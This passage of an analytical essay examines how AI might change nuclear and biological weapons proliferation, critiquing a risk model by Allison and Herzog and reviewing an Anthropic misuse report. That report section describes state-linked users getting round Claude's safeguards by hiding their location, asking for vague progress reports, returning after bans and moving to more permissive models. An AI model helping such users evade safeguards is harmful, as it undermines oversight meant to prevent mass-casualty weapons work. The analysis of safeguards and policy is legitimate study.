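Better detection almost removes the risk if AI progress is slow, halves it at the middle speed, and does very little at the highest speed. Allison and Herzog therefore conclude that if progress is fastest, governments would have to control the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

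Almost all of this depends on when P overtakes D. The formula gives a 98 per cent chance of detection when P is 10 points behind and 12 per cent when it is 10 points ahead. Once P has overtaken D, each year adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 times 90 per cent). With ordinary detection, P overtakes D after about 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years, leaving 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 years of the decade. Multiplying those remaining years by 0.045 gives nearly the same figures as the table. At the highest speed, the ambitious programme delays the date when P overtakes D by only about four months.

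The crossing date depends on scores that Allison and Herzog chose. They say their results are stable when the starting gap changes by 20 per cent, but only the ranking of the scenarios is. If P started at 14 instead of 20, their formulas would give about 0.06 in the slowest scenario instead of 0.17.

The attempt rate comes from a guess that each of ten advanced states has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme, or 0.05 programmes a year in total. The check was a count of programmes begun and discovered since 1991, which gave 0.06 a year. That count leaves out any programmes that nobody found.

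The model's worst result depends most on the assumption that states make more attempts when programmes become easier. Going from limited to transformative AI raises the expected number from 0.17 to 0.40, and adding this assumption raises it to 1.44. Allison and Herzog say that they had no precedent for the size of this response and chose one that seemed plausible, so the model can't be evidence that easier programmes cause more attempts.

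The model also counts every undetected attempt as a success, although many well-funded programmes failed for other reasons. If half of these attempts failed anyway, the number of new arsenals would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. The model gives each attempt only one chance of being detected, but a real programme lasts for years. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding a programme each year, they would have a 41 per cent chance of finding it within five years.

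One of the article's policy claims doesn't fit its formula. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their formula, it would lower the risk by about 6 per cent, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall from 90 to 85 per cent.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and it is useful for that. They also acknowledge a more optimistic view, which they attribute to Montgomery, that states often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because a country will already have people who use it, an argument that is stronger for office work than for running a plant.

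### What Anthropic saw in 2026

Most evidence of how states use AI comes from the companies that supply the AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes the five cases of worrying biological research mentioned earlier.

Anthropic could see users' requests, the documents they shared and some account information. Working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude had used it anyway, for research that could serve medicine or weapons. In one case the documents indicated that the work would be done at a military research institute, and in others they mentioned state-supported research. One researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about the subject of the work.

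The purpose of the research has to be inferred, and Anthropic did not infer one. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research at the military institute into a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

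Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber has long experience of such programmes and may be right, but nothing Anthropic published establishes this. He also told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons. Anthropic did not say whether any of the five cases came from those countries.

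The scientists' efforts to avoid detection are weaker evidence of harmful intent than they seem. Anthropic bars whole countries from its service, so a vaccine researcher in one of them would also have to hide his location to use it. The scientists did not state any harmful intent, but this is weak evidence of innocence because, as Anthropic points out, many scientists in the Soviet programme did not know what their work was for.

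Headlines were worded less carefully. NDTV Profit's *Threat Actors Tried Using Claude AI To Make Bioweapons* and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* both state the purpose as fact, although the Free Press Journal article explains that the work may have been legitimate. "Blocked" is also only partly accurate. In one case, Anthropic's automatic filters stopped the requests first identified, and in another they confined the user to weaker models. In the other three, the filters let most of the work go ahead, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

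The cases provide little evidence about resource uplift. Anthropic estimated that the user of the weaker models got limited, mostly clerical help. Another user had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour, which probably saved a good deal of writing but no laboratory work. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

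A case outside biology comes closer to showing AI replacing staff. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on guided rockets, with several copies of the model working as a small team. The group test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and could not say how many engineers it would otherwise have needed. The group already had the hardware and some expertise.

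In these cases, people in existing institutions used AI for work they were already doing or planning. None of the cases shows a government starting a programme because AI had made it cheaper. If Weber is right about who these people were, the immediate effect would be better or faster programmes in states that already have them. That would be serious, but it would not increase the number of proliferators.

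### Why states and groups may respond differently

Groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State already wanted these weapons but lacked the ability to make them. Most states have far more ability but do not want the weapons. The same improvement in capability is therefore more likely to change what a motivated group tries than to persuade a government to seek these weapons.

A small group would still need a much larger improvement than a state to succeed. Twenty people working for ten years supply 200 person-years, while the lowest estimate for a small nuclear programme was 1,500. Even if AI halved the requirement to 750, the group would have only about a quarter of the labour, and no plant or material. For a state that could spare 1,000 person-years, the same halving could make a programme feasible. A group's shortfall is probably smaller for biological weapons, which need less plant.

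A state that feels threatened may also give up its programme in return for protection from another government. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of later studies, report that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Nobody can offer such a guarantee to a secret group that wants mass casualties, so stopping one depends more on police and intelligence work. That work could become much harder if the group needed fewer people, because a plot with fifteen conspirators instead of twenty may lack the one who would have talked.

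### Which policies depend on which constraint

If AI mainly speeds up design and analysis, controls on nuclear material and enrichment equipment keep most of their value, because a programme with a finished design still can't build a weapon until it has the material. In that case, inspectors should keep watching production closely, and governments would gain little from redesigning the whole system of controls around AI.

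If AI helps states to build plants or make the equipment themselves, export controls would lose some of their force, since fewer parts would cross a border. Monitoring would have to rely more on environmental traces, satellite images and information from insiders. Allison and Herzog propose that governments, inspectors and technology companies develop tools for this monitoring together before a crisis. In their model, when AI is advancing fast, making an improvement two years earlier does more good than doubling its size.

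Controls on materials are weaker in biology, where supplies and equipment have many legitimate buyers. If AI supplies practical skill or replaces scarce experts, safeguards on the models matter more. Anthropic concluded from its cases that filters can't reliably distinguish a medical project from a harmful one, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have verified. Weber wants the same restriction, which would slow established researchers as well as novices. Filters aimed at known weapons were not meant to do that.

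Such safeguards work only while a proliferator has no equally good alternative. After Anthropic banned the accounts in one of its cases, the operator was back within days and began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that ran without Claude. A safeguard on a single model may therefore delay a proliferator less than its developer hopes, although forcing a user onto a weaker model still reduces the help available. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily, and points to gaps in US rules on risky research and in the screening of DNA orders, which applies regardless of the model the customer used.

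Monitoring by AI companies is most useful if AI lets a weapons programme become so small that it leaves few other signs, because its requests to the AI are then evidence of the programme. Anthropic learned of research that its users were trying to describe only vaguely, and shared findings with the authorities. But a company that bans every suspicious user can no longer monitor them. Governments would need to decide when monitoring a user is more useful than banning them, a decision the company usually makes alone at present.

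If most states that could build a weapon hold back because they lack a motive, the policies that matter most have little to do with AI. Singh and Way's results point to outside threats and missing security guarantees as motives, and a government that loses confidence in an ally may start a programme even if AI hasn't made it cheaper.
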